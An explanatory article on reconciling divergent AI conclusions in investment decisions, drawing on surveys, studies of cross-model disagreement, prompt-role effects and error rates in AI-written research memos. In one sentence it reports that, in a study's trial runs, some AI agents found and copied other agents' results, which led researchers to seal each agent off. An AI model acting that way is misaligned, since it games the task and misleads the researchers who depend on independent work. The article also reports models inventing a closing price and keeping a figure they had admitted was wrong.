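# Reconciling divergent AI conclusions in investment decisions

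## Consulting several AI models about one investment

Large language models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that produce text in response to written requests. Investors now ask these models about companies, shares and funds, and often get different answers when they put the same question to several models. One output (one answer from one model, including its conclusion, numbers and stated reasons) may contain a valuation far above a company's market price and a buy rating, while another contains a valuation below that price and a sell rating. Both may read like competent work.

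The investor then reconciles the outputs, which means explaining why they differ, correcting whatever can be checked, and reaching a reasoned conclusion on what remains. People did this long before AI, since analysts at different banks have long published different valuations of the same company. But a private investor who once needed a subscription or a favour to get a fourth opinion can now get one in a few minutes, and can easily collect more valuations than they know how to use.

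### Price, earnings and fair value

Anyone can look up the price at which buyers and sellers currently trade a share, but what the share is worth is a matter of judgment. A fair value estimate is one such judgment, and it is useful only because it may differ from the price. If a share trades at $85 and an estimate of $100 is correct, the share is a bargain.

A common shortcut to a fair value runs through earnings per share, which is a company's yearly profit divided by the number of its shares. A company with $500 million of profit and 100 million shares earns $5.00 a share. Dividing the price by that figure gives the price-earnings multiple. At a price of $85 and earnings of $5.00 the multiple is 17, meaning that buyers pay $17 for each dollar of yearly profit. To get a fair value, the analyst turns the sum around:

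fair value = earnings per share × the multiple the company deserves

Analysts judge what multiple a stock deserves by looking at similar companies, how fast profits might grow and what could go wrong, and reasonable people choose different multiples. With earnings of $5.00, each extra point on the multiple adds $5 to the fair value. Earnings leave less room for opinion because last year's profit is in the accounts, but analysts still have to forecast next year's.

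Most investors also want to know whether they would have done better by buying the whole market. They can tell from the excess return, which is the return on a share, including dividends, minus the return on a benchmark such as a stock index over the same period. If a share returns 8% while the index returns 11%, the excess return is minus 3 percentage points. An investor who correctly predicted that the share would rise and bought it would still have earned more from the index.

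### What investors ask for

Investors often ask models for help that involves no valuation, such as summarising an annual report, explaining a term or comparing two funds. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults by SoFi, which offers investment accounts, nearly half of the investors who use AI said they use it to compare investment options, and a similar share to research stocks or companies. But nearly 80% of the AI users had also asked for specific recommendations, according to Boston 25 News' *AI investing survey 2026*.

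The investment firm Intelligent Alpha runs a benchmark in which ten AI models predict corporate earnings using company filings, analysts' forecasts, earnings call transcripts and up to ten web searches. Business Standard reported that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result up to then.

A rating reduces the analysis to a verdict (buy, hold or sell) or a score. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score all 35 companies in Spain's main stock index from 0 to 1 on how likely each company seemed to beat the index. They collected the scores on the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026.

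Of these requests, asking for a fair value gives the investor the most to scrutinize, because the model has to give a specific number that they can break down and check, while a bare "buy" gives them very little to check.

### What an answer depends on

An AI model learns from a large body of text that stops at some date, and different companies train their models on different text. Business Standard pointed out that a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 already has that month's events in its training data, so its answer is no evidence of foresight. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has argued that the training data lacks the practical techniques that trading firms keep secret.

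A model may retrieve fresh data in addition to using its training. *Best AI search tools for stock analysis in 2026*, a newsletter article from Invest with AI, describes the usual steps. The system breaks the request into several search queries, sends them to a search engine, copies the text of the first ten or twenty results for each, sorts that text by relevance and writes an answer with citations. According to the article, Claude searches with Brave, Google's models with Google and nearly all the rest with Bing. If that is right, two models may work from different pages about the same company even when given the same prompt. The investor can also supply documents directly if the model accepts them. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk uploaded official company filings to only three of their four models because the free version of Gemini did not accept attachments when they began.

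Their experiment also shows how much the wording of a request can leave open or specify. In the simplest version, they told the model to act as a financial manager and score each stock on its expected return over one month, using any method it chose. The structured version prescribed six groups of indicators, with two measures in each and a fixed weight for every measure and group. The price-earnings multiple, for instance, made up 60% of the valuation group, which made up 20% of the total, so it determined 12% of the score, and a lower multiple raised the score. Under the simple wording, it could have counted for half the score or for nothing. In the third version, a person reviewed the structured answer and sent back corrections over several rounds, fixing arithmetic errors, outdated figures and misread ratios.

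Ordinary users also get divergent answers without intending to. The Korea Times' *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026), an Associated Press report on a Gallup poll, includes a warning that the advice can vary with how people ask. For the same company, the answer to "Is this a good company?" can easily be yes while the answer to "Is this share worth $85?" is no.

Finally, chance affects the answers. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely. If it picks "18" where it could have picked "16", the rest of the answer builds on 18. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same request, which is called run-to-run variation. Cross-model disagreement is the difference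 between models, given the same request and information, that goes beyond this variation. An investor who has asked each model only once cannot tell how much of the gap between their answers comes from run-to-run variation and how much from cross-model disagreement.

### Who decides: three arrangements

What a disagreement means in practice depends on how much the investor has handed over.

In the most cautious arrangement, the model advises and a person decides. CFA Institute (2026), the professional body for investment analysts, describes AI as this kind of adviser: a layer on top of other software that interacts with a human analyst, who keeps oversight and accountability. The analyst can ignore the output. If four models disagree, the analyst sees four reports and has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

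A firm can go further and let the model decide subject to approval. This is usually called having a human in the loop: a person must approve, change or reject the output before it takes effect. When France's financial markets regulator surveyed firms for the AMF's *The use of AI by financial market participants in France* (2026), this kind of human check ranked highest among the safeguards they had adopted. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), three in four asset-management and private-equity organisations required human validation of what their AI agents produce. (An agent is a model that can carry out a task in several steps using tools, such as a web browser or a trading account.) Here the reviewer starts from a proposal and may not see that the models disagreed, because some systems have several models vote and pass on only the winning answer. The AMF found such voting still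 rare.

In the most hands-off arrangement, the model trades and a person watches. Nof1, a start-up, tested this in a public contest called Alpha Arena. It gave eight models $10,000 each and let them trade US technology stocks for two weeks, four times over, under different conditions. Business Standard reported that the models lost about a third of the total money and that models given identical instructions traded very differently. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* quotes eToro's UK head as saying that some private investors have begun to use agents to monitor markets and execute trades. Under this arrangement, nobody has to reconcile conflicting conclusions before a trade goes through. The person watching can stop the next trade or try to reverse the last one at the current market price.

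The line between AI advice and AI decisions blurs in practice. A person who approves every proposal without reading it has in effect let the AI decide, regardless of the firm's written policy. A private investor who copies each "buy" recommendation into a brokerage app has done much the same. Legal responsibility does not automatically fall on the person or system that made the choice.

### How common this is

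Surveys of private investors' use of AI are hard to compare. eToro's *Retail investors flock to AI tools* (2025) reports that 19% of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries used AI tools to pick or alter investments in August 2025, up from 13% a year earlier. eToro is a broker with an interest in the trend, and it did not specify which tools it meant, as Euronews (2025) noted, so the 19% may include software that doesn't use language models. In July 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked a broader question of a younger group, 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Four in five had used AI for help with investing, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*.

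The gap between 19% and 80% is probably mostly due to differences in who answered and what counted as use. Looking up what an index fund is counts as help with investing, even though it doesn't change a portfolio. In a French survey from autumn 2025, 8% of people who hold investment products told the AMF that they frequently use AI to guide or change their investments, 33% said they do so occasionally, and 59% said they never do.

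Many investment firms use AI, but few let it make decisions. *Most asset managers are using AI* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that 55% of the 131 asset managers Mercer surveyed in early 2026 had built AI into at least one investment process, but only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions on recommendations or trades. Managers commonly used it to generate ideas, process unstructured data and look for signals, and far fewer used it to construct portfolios or execute trades. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, found a similar pattern in a broader 2025 survey of more than 700 firms. Of the 836 uses of AI that firms described, 87% were purely internal and just 19 concerned portfolio optimisation. So for most professionals, it is still a person who deals with conflicting AI outputs.

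### Products that ask several models at once

An investor can compare models by hand, but software companies have started to sell the comparison as a feature. Microsoft offers a mode called Model Council in Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot software. Model Council runs one question through an OpenAI GPT model and an Anthropic Claude model at the same time. It keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where the two agree, where they diverge and what each contributes that the other lacks. The feature is experimental, and users need a paid licence, a place in Microsoft's early-access programme and an administrator who has switched on Anthropic's models.

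Keeping both full reports is the valuable part, because a summary can misstate a disagreement and a reader who has the originals can check it. Microsoft also suggests that users can choose an output, or combine several, "with higher confidence". That follows only if agreement between GPT and Claude is good evidence that both are right, which needs its own argument.

Perplexity, an AI search company, includes a comparable council mode in its $200-a-month plan. According to the newsletter Invest with AI, it runs a request through different models and reports where they agree and the key differences. The newsletter also describes Grok 4.2, an earlier release of xAI's model, which passes each request to four agents. This looks similar on the screen, but the four agents are part of one company's product and may well share most of their training, so their agreement is not equivalent to agreement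 among four separate models.

An investor's own estimate is the valuation they write down before reading any output. It is useful information, but none of these products includes it unless the investor types it in.

### Four valuations of a pump maker

In a hypothetical example, an investor is considering a pump maker that trades at $85 a share. Before consulting any model, the investor writes down their own estimate of its value, $76 a share, which is 16 times earnings of $4.75 a share. They then send four models the same request for a fair value, a rating and the numbers behind them.

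| | Earnings per share | Multiple | Fair value | Compared with $85 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $5.00 | 20 | $100 | +18% | Buy |
| Model B | $5.00 | 18 | $90 | +6% | Hold |
| Model C | $5.00 | 14 | $70 | −18% | Sell |
| Model D | $6.50 | 18 | $117 | +38% | Buy |
| Mean of the four models | | | $94.25 | +11% | |
| Investor's own estimate | $4.75 | 16 | $76 | −11% | |

The highest valuation exceeds the lowest by $47, more than half the share price. Two models recommend buying, one holding and one selling. Counting the ratings gives a lean towards buying, and averaging the fair values gives $94.25, about 11% above the market price. The figure the investor wrote down first is about 11% below the market price.

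## How much AI models disagree, and about what

The four valuations of the pump maker span $47, and each comes from a single answer. Part of a gap like that may come from real differences between the models, and part from chance, the way the investor phrased the request, or models answering about different periods.

### Four kinds of difference

Besides run-to-run variation and cross-model disagreement, answers can differ because of the wording of the request or the period they cover.

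Differences due to wording appear when an investor asks the same model about the same company but changes the request, for example by telling the model to act as a cautious analyst or by adding a page of instructions to a bare question.

Two models may appear to contradict each other because their answers cover different periods, which can happen when the request doesn't specify a time horizon. A lost contract can lower a share price tomorrow and hardly matter in five years, so "sell" for the next week and "buy" for the next five years may both be right.

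An investor can put a gap down to cross-model disagreement only after ruling out the other three.

| Kind of difference | What the investor changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Nothing; the same request goes into a new chat | Model, wording, documents, horizon |
| Wording | The phrasing, the role or the instructions | Model, documents, horizon |
| Time horizon | The period the answer covers | Model, documents, all other wording |
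| Cross-model disagreement | The model | Wording, documents, horizon |

The new chat matters because each request includes the earlier messages in the conversation and anything the product remembers about the user.

### Why each model needs at least two runs

Suppose an investor asks two models to value a share and gets $50 from Model X and $60 from Model Y, then asks both again. If the second answers are $51 and $61, each model's valuation has barely changed, and the $10 gap looks like cross-model disagreement. If the second answers are $58 and $52, Model X's valuation is now the higher one, and the first gap was probably chance. The investor can't tell these cases apart after one run, because the first answers are the same in both.

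The calculation uses the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. For any two numbers, the variance is half the squared difference between them. Averaging a model's two runs halves the run-to-run variance without removing it, so the investor subtracts the half that is left:

cross-model variance = variance of the models' averages − (run-to-run variance ÷ 2)

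If one model's two runs produce $50 and $51 and another's produce $60 and $61, the run-to-run variance is 0.5. The models' averages, $50.50 and $60.50, have a variance of 50. Subtracting half the run-to-run variance leaves a cross-model variance of 49.75, or a standard deviation of about $7. If the runs instead produce $50 and $58 for the first model and $60 and $52 for the second, the run-to-run variance is 32 and the averages, $54 and $56, have a variance of only 2. The same subtraction gives 2 − 16 = −14. A true variance can't be negative, so the investor reads this as no sign of cross-model disagreement.

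Checking whether a model's rating is consistent takes at least two runs, but two runs are a weak test. If a model answers "buy" 70% of the time and "sell" 30% of the time, two runs will match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the model will appear consistent when it isn't. Two different models with these same tendencies would give opposite ratings 42% of the time, even though there is no underlying disagreement between them.

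Researchers skip repeat runs too, usually because of cost. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reanalysed each published paper once, and the team acknowledged that it did not know how much the results would change if different agents repeated the work.

### Six providers and 133,867 headlines

In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) put the same question about share prices to AI models from six providers: OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. They used 133,867 news headlines from 2023 and 2024 about 3,895 US stocks.

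The researchers asked each model to act as a financial expert and analyse how the headline could affect the company's share price over the next day, week and month. For each horizon, the model had to give a label (GOOD, BAD or UNKNOWN), a sentiment score from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), and a reason of fewer than 30 words. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero, so the software should take the most probable word every time.

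| | Next day | Next week | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentiment score | 65.2 | 46.3 | 55.8 |
| Average standard deviation across providers | 8.4 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| The same, as a share of the average score | 13% | 31% | 15% |

If three models score a headline 50, 50 and 65, the standard deviation is 8.7. If they score it 50, 50 and 75, it is 14.4. The providers' labels also differed more for the next week than for the next day. All the providers gave the same label on at least half of the headlines for the next day, but on at most a quarter for the next week.

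Scores varied about as much by time horizon as by provider. Cheng and colleagues found that a single provider's scores for the same headline across three horizons had a standard deviation averaging 14.8 points, slightly more than the spread between providers even for the next week.

The providers' scores for the next day and the next week differed less on long or difficult headlines than on others, but their scores for the next month differed more.

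One of the headlines reported that the cinema chain AMC had sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there instead. The six providers gave these labels and scores:

| Provider | Next day | Next week | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Good, 70 | Bad, 40 | Unknown, 50 |
| Azure OpenAI | Good, 70 | Bad, 40 | Unknown, 50 |
| Google | Bad, 35 | Unknown, 50 | Good, 70 |
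| Meta | Good, 75 | Bad, 30 | Unknown, 50 |
| Mistral | Good, 75 | Unknown, 50 | Bad, 30 |
| OpenAI | Bad, 40 | Unknown, 50 | Good, 70 |

For the next day, Google's model labeled the deal "bad", citing the revenue AMC would lose, and Mistral's labeled it "good", citing the cash AMC would receive. Both descriptions of the deal are fair. For a month ahead, the two labels were reversed.

OpenAI and Azure OpenAI were both running the same model, GPT-4o mini, yet one provider's next-day answer was BAD with a score of 40 and the other's was GOOD with a score of 70. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in the hidden instructions each provider adds, the computing setup and later processing. Their measure therefore compares products, and some of the spread it picks up isn't strictly disagreement between models.

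### How much of it is noise

Cheng and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects systematic differences in reasoning. To test this, they took each year's 1,000 most disputed headlines and reduced every written reason to a short cause and a short effect. They converted these phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical phrases and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between two providers' causes was 0.391 when they gave the same label and 0.295 when their labels differed. For effects, the averages were 0.370 and 0.250.

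This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model had to give its label first and its reason last, so it had already written GOOD or BAD when it explained its choice. If two runs of the same model happened to give opposite labels, they would also give different reasons.

Patterns in each provider's answers across many headlines are more convincing, since chance should mostly average out. When the cause was technological, the models from Google and Mistral were more likely to answer GOOD, while Anthropic's tended towards BAD. When it concerned corporate governance, OpenAI and Azure OpenAI more often gave GOOD, and Anthropic and Google more often gave UNKNOWN. In overall reasoning style, OpenAI and Azure OpenAI formed a separate group. A working method should produce this result, because they are the same model under two names.

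Some of the disagreement is therefore probably stable. An investor can't tell from the study how much, because it measures spread from only one answer per provider at each horizon. Setting the temperature to zero reduces run-to-run variation but may not eliminate it.

### Returns and trading after a disagreement

Shares did slightly worse after the providers had disagreed about them. Cheng and colleagues found no reliable link between disagreement and the next day's return. Over the rest of the week, a one-standard-deviation increase in the spread between providers was associated with a 0.12% lower return, and the same increase in the spread between horizons with a 0.14% lower return. Over a month, again excluding the first day, the return was 0.33% lower for a one-standard-deviation increase in the spread between providers.

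Their explanation follows an argument that the economist E. M. Miller made in 1977. Investors who think a share is too expensive often can't easily bet against it, so when opinions differ, the optimists set the price, and it later falls back.

The argument depends on investors acting on the models' output. If they do, the effect should weaken when ChatGPT, the most popular product, is down. During ChatGPT outages, the link between disagreement and returns over the rest of the week shrank by 67%. The result depends somewhat on how one measures disagreement, though. When the researchers used the three labels instead of a five-step ranking of the scores, the effect over the rest of the week was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

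When the spread between providers was one standard deviation wider, abnormal trading volume the next day was also higher, by 4.64% of its standard deviation. For the spread between horizons, the figure was 7.04%. Private investors bought more and sold more, with no clear shift toward buying or selling, which is consistent with people drawing opposite conclusions from the same news.

These small averages, taken over roughly 100,000 observations, don't help an investor decide whether the optimistic or the pessimistic model is right about a particular share.

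The models are also old, and most of them (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 and an early Mistral model) were small, cheap versions even in 2024. More capable models may well agree more. Each model was given only a headline and a company name, whereas an investor would normally supply financial accounts or let the model search, and every result comes from a single prompt wording.

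In *Discussion of "When Machines Disagree"*, Hwang (2026) also questioned whether the spread between models tracks actual disagreement among investors, and proposed comparing it with the spread of analysts' forecasts, arguments on social media and trading data. He also questioned whether investors write requests like the one in the study. The study leaves out differences between answers from the same model, which can arise because two people phrase the question differently, because responses vary randomly, or because the product has different information about each person. The outage test keeps all six providers in the disagreement measure even when ChatGPT is down. Hwang would recalculate it for the remaining five, since those were the tools investors still had.

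### Leanings that survive repetition

Repeating each request shows whether a model favors one answer or chooses almost at random. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your AI, Not Your View* for 427 large US stocks, using six models from 2024–2025: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Llama 4 Scout and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

For each stock, the model received invented arguments, half for buying and half for selling. Every argument described an event that would move the price by 5%, up or down, so the evidence balanced exactly. The model had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times per stock, with the arguments in a new random order each time. The preference score is the difference between the number of buys and the number of sells, divided by ten, so a nine-to-one split either way gives 0.8.

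Depending on the industry, Llama 4 Scout averaged between 0.75 and 0.96, DeepSeek-V3 between 0.63 and 0.84, and GPT-4.1 between 0.34 and 0.48. A model choosing by coin toss would average about 0.25, because ten tosses rarely split evenly, so GPT-4.1's choices were not far from random. When the evidence is balanced, a single answer predicts Llama 4 Scout's next answer fairly well but GPT-4.1's poorly.

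Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies, but the score can't show that because it doesn't distinguish buy answers from sell answers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 for the largest companies and 0.67 for the smallest, which means its answers about large companies were more consistent, whether they were to buy or to sell.

A separate test measured which way the models lean by setting momentum arguments (a share that has been rising will keep rising) against contrarian ones (a share that has fallen will recover). All six models chose the contrarian side more often, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. An investor comparing these models would not notice this leaning, because they all lean the same way.

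The leanings also resisted contrary evidence. A model almost always changed its answer when the researchers supplied only arguments against its preference, but it did so far less often when they included a minority of supporting arguments. In the momentum test, most models reversed their choices less than 60% of the time, even when the contrary arguments predicted a price move of 15% and the supporting ones 5%. The arguments were artificial, and Lee and colleagues concede that a model built to reason step by step might simply add up the percentages.

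### How wording changes the reading of a filing

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's three ways of asking for a stock score differed in many respects. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) changed only the role in the request, such as short seller (someone who profits when a price falls), risk manager or long-term investor. They used 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from S&P 500 companies and twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models ranged from Llama 3, the oldest, to the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families, the newest. The study did not include the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

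Each model had to give two scores between −1 and +1, one that could reflect the role and one that was supposed to be a neutral reading of the evidence, the same whoever was asking. The neutral score still shifted by an average of 0.20 across the four roles with the strongest effects. The shift was only 0.02 for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and 0.40 for the smallest Llama.

The role could have had this effect by steering the search towards different passages of the report. To test this, the researchers gave every role the same eight excerpts. On average, 69% of the effect remained, so most of it came from how the models interpreted the text. In the short-seller role, the typical model kept 89% of the effect.

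This difference comes from the wording of the prompt. An investor who tells one model to think like a short seller and sends another a plain question will probably mistake it for disagreement between the models. Describing the user instead of assigning the model a role reduces the difference. When Asaad and colleagues replaced "you are a short seller" with a note that the user worries about losses, the effect that remained on identical excerpts fell by another 51% to 87%, depending on the model, but it did not disappear in any of the twelve models.

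Asaad and colleagues also cite earlier research on foreign bias in financial models, the tendency to evaluate companies differently depending on their country. If two models differ in this bias, careful wording alone won't make their answers agree.

### Many agents, one dataset

Some of the best evidence on run-to-run variation comes from academic research in which AI agents repeated the same data analysis dozens of times. This task is closer to an analyst's work than rating a headline is, because the agent has to choose its own method.

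Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, built on a project in which 164 research teams had tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in European stock index futures. They gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and ran it 158 times. Because the model and instructions never changed, the spread in its answers is entirely run-to-run variation.

The size of the disagreement depended on how much the question left open. One hypothesis concerned the share of trading that brokers did for clients, which the data record directly. At least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, a fall of 3.7% a year. Another concerned market efficiency, which a researcher can measure in several ways. A quarter of the runs gave −2.7% a year or lower and a quarter gave +1.6% or higher, so runs of the same model with the same instructions differed even on the direction of the change. The human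 teams' answers varied more than the runs' on most questions, but not all.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) compared two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the study, 100 Sonnet agents and 50 Opus agents tested six hypotheses about trading in an S&P 500 fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent worked in a sealed environment because some agents in trial runs had found and copied others' results.

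The middle half of the agents' estimates of annual growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points. Nearly all of that spread came from whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares. Agents that counted dollars found growth of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6%. Both measures are standard, and they can move in opposite directions when share prices rise. Estimates hardly differed among agents that used the same measure.

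The repetition also showed that each model favored a particular method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which shows whether one return helps to predict the next. Every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price swings over shorter and longer periods. This cross-model disagreement arose between two models from the same company.

As a check, Gao and Xiao ran 35 agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Their typical estimate for the gap between buying and selling prices, −6.2% a year, almost exactly matched the Claude agents'. To measure volume, 34 of the 35 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Two Codex agents would therefore nearly always have used the same method for volume, while two Claude agents would have used different methods about half the time.

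Letting the agents comment on one another's work barely narrowed the spread. Showing them the five top-rated reports narrowed it sharply in places, but apparently because the agents copied what they read. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. An investor who pastes one model's report into another model's chat risks the same copying, so it is safer to collect separate answers first.

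Vague instructions can make an agent's results vary between runs even when it is only trying to reproduce a published result. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) traces much of this variation to four decisions about survey data, such as how to treat people who gave no answer about their income. The original study's archived code specified all four, but the agents worked without it, and the study's text and supplement did not mention them. The agents made these decisions differently from run to run, and the number of respondents in the analysis changed by up to about 1,000. An agent asked for a fair value has to make the same kind of decision if the request doesn't define "earnings".

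### What the trading contests can show

Alpha Arena, Nof1's public contest, appears to be a direct test of disagreement between AI models. Every model receives the same instructions, so wording cannot explain the differences in their trading.

The four rounds don't rule out chance, because Nof1 changed the conditions each time and so never repeated a run. Trading also magnifies small chance differences. A model that happens to buy a share on Monday has less cash and a different portfolio on Tuesday, so its next prompt differs from that of a model that didn't buy. After two weeks, two copies of the same model could have ended up with very different results. Nof1 could measure this by giving each model several accounts under the same conditions and comparing the gaps between a model's own accounts with the gaps between models.

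## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Running two models repeatedly can show that a gap between them is more than chance, but not what causes it. Two valuations of the same company can differ for five reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

| Cause | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Different facts | One model takes the company's debt from this year's report, another from last year's | Checking the source |
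| Different definitions or horizons | One model counts a one-off gain as earnings, another leaves it out | Restating the question |
| Calculation errors | A model multiplies $5.00 by 18 and gets $95 | Redoing the sum |
| Different assumptions about the future | One model expects sales to grow 8% a year, another 3% | Judgment |
| Different weights on agreed facts | Both models report that one customer brings in a third of sales, but only one lowers its multiple for it | Judgment |

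An investor can settle a disagreement about debt or arithmetic in a few minutes without having any view of the company. Disagreements about sales growth over the next five years are harder to settle because the figures don't exist yet. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which grades AI-built valuation models against the work of professionals, points out that competent analysts can reasonably differ on revenue growth, operating margins, discount rates and target prices. Two models' results can therefore still differ after every check, even if neither model contains a mistake.

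It helps to know which assumption causes a disagreement. *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model* (2026) values a company with no revenue yet at 100 million Swiss francs. The inputs are the probability of reaching each of several milestones, the value of reaching it, and a discount rate of 30% (the yearly rate at which the analyst marks down money expected later). Lowering every probability by ten percentage points reduces the value to 77 million, and raising every probability by ten points increases it to 123 million. Two analysts who disagree about the 100 million can find out whether they differ on a probability, a milestone's value or the discount rate, and then argue about that number alone.

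### Wrong facts in good-looking memos

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written research contradicts its own sources. Four AI agents, running GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Flash, wrote 1,440 memos on 30 large US companies, each from official documents for a single quarter. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared them with those documents.

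The documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent. But a memo contained around 50 or 60 claims, and between 37% and 41% of the memos had at least one that was wrong. If errors fell independently, the chance of at least one error among *n* claims with error rate *p* would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the GPT-5.5 agent's errors were independent, about 68% of its memos would contain at least one, given 63 claims per memo and an error rate of 1.77%. The actual share was 37% because the errors clustered, with an average of three in each affected memo. At these rates, an investor who collects one memo from each agent will have an average of between one and two that contradict the filings somewhere.

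An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found four recurring kinds of error. Some memos described events from after the period they covered. Some had the right item with the wrong size or sign. Others took a number from the neighbouring row of a table, or confused two concepts, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow (which also subtracts spending on buildings and equipment). *Fin-RATE* (2026), which tests models on company filings, lists similar errors, including wrong periods, wrong units and the wrong metric.

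An agent can also wrongly report that a company did not disclose a figure. A memo on Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three places, although the earnings release reported a rise of 0.8%. The GPT-5.5 agent made 132 such false statements, the Qwen agent made two and the others made none. Investors should therefore check "not disclosed" as they would any other claim.

### Definitions and sums

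Some disagreements that look like differences of opinion come from an undefined term in the question. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) gave seven models the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls and asked them to score qualities such as sentiment and political risk. In a Best Buy call from November 2024, management talked about import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited the tariffs and scored political risk at 0.75. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but scored political risk at 0.00. The models disagreed about whether tariffs count as political risk, which an investor could have specified in the question.

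Qwen and Anthropic's model gave more than 99% of the calls a political-risk score of zero. Every model had instructions to return zero if the text made no explicit reference to political risk, and these two applied them strictly. The other five found some political risk in 12% to 42% of the same calls.

Models also use scales differently. Across all the measures, about a third of the variation in scores came from some models consistently scoring higher or lower than others. If one model gives a company 0.7 and another gives it 0.5, the investor should compare their scores for other companies before treating the gap as a disagreement about this company.

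In a valuation, "earnings" is the word most likely to cause a disagreement over definitions. Companies report profit under official accounting rules, and many also publish an adjusted figure that leaves out one-time items. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) used an earlier GPT model to forecast adjusted earnings per share, and the model's adjustments did not always match those in a standard database of analysts' figures. Two models' figures for "earnings per share" may therefore measure different quantities.

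Models can still miscalculate a measure that is precisely defined. Boustanifar and Mansouri also asked the models to count the specific items in the text of each call, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. The models agreed less on this ratio than on any other measure. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two models put the calls in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, averaged 0.23.

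The researchers traced much of the disagreement to errors in counting words, which any word processor can do. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The word totals were worse, ranging from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. DeepSeek's model wrote that it had estimated the total by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When the researchers put in the true word count and changed nothing else, the correlation rose to 0.47.

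Newer models agree more closely on this ratio. In a smaller test with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, Boustanifar and Mansouri found a correlation of 0.61 between the two, up from 0.37.

The same shift appears in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which has AI agents build financial spreadsheets. When the Claude and GPT agents got the final calculation wrong, the cause was a misreading of the task or a lack of professional judgment in 85% of cases, and an error in building or delivering the spreadsheet in only 13%. For the other agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. An investor using a strong model should still redo the calculations, but is more likely to find the mistake in what went into them.

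### The Spanish regulator's catalogue of failures

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk used ten months of stock scores to identify 22 types of failure, which they sorted into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Took the accounts of Amadeus Fire for those of Amadeus IT Group; combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price; made up a closing price of 18.40 | Different facts |
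| Financial interpretation | Treated a low price-earnings multiple as a bad sign; turned the word "overvalued" into a multiple of 22; combined debt in dollars with a market value in euros | Different definitions, or what looks like a difference in weights |
| Computation | Reported a weighted score of 0.71 where the correct result was 0.56; replaced missing earnings with zero | Calculation errors |
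| Self-checking and transparency | Admitted an error in a company's return on equity and kept using the wrong figure; gave every bank the same score of 0.85; cut a score from 0.58 to 0.55 for "uncertainty" | Hides the cause |

Error and judgment can be hard to tell apart. When a model treats a low multiple as a bad sign, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk count this as a misunderstanding, because a low multiple can mean that a share is cheap. But it can also mean that buyers expect profits to fall, and a model that gave this reason would be making an argument that the investor has to weigh. If the model gives no reason, the investor should ask for one before attributing the difference to judgment.

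Disagreements are hardest to trace when a model's method is not transparent. One model produced a score of 0.72 but could not reproduce the factors or weights behind it. Without those, the score cannot be usefully compared with another model's, and the sensible course is to ask again with the method specified or to exclude the output.

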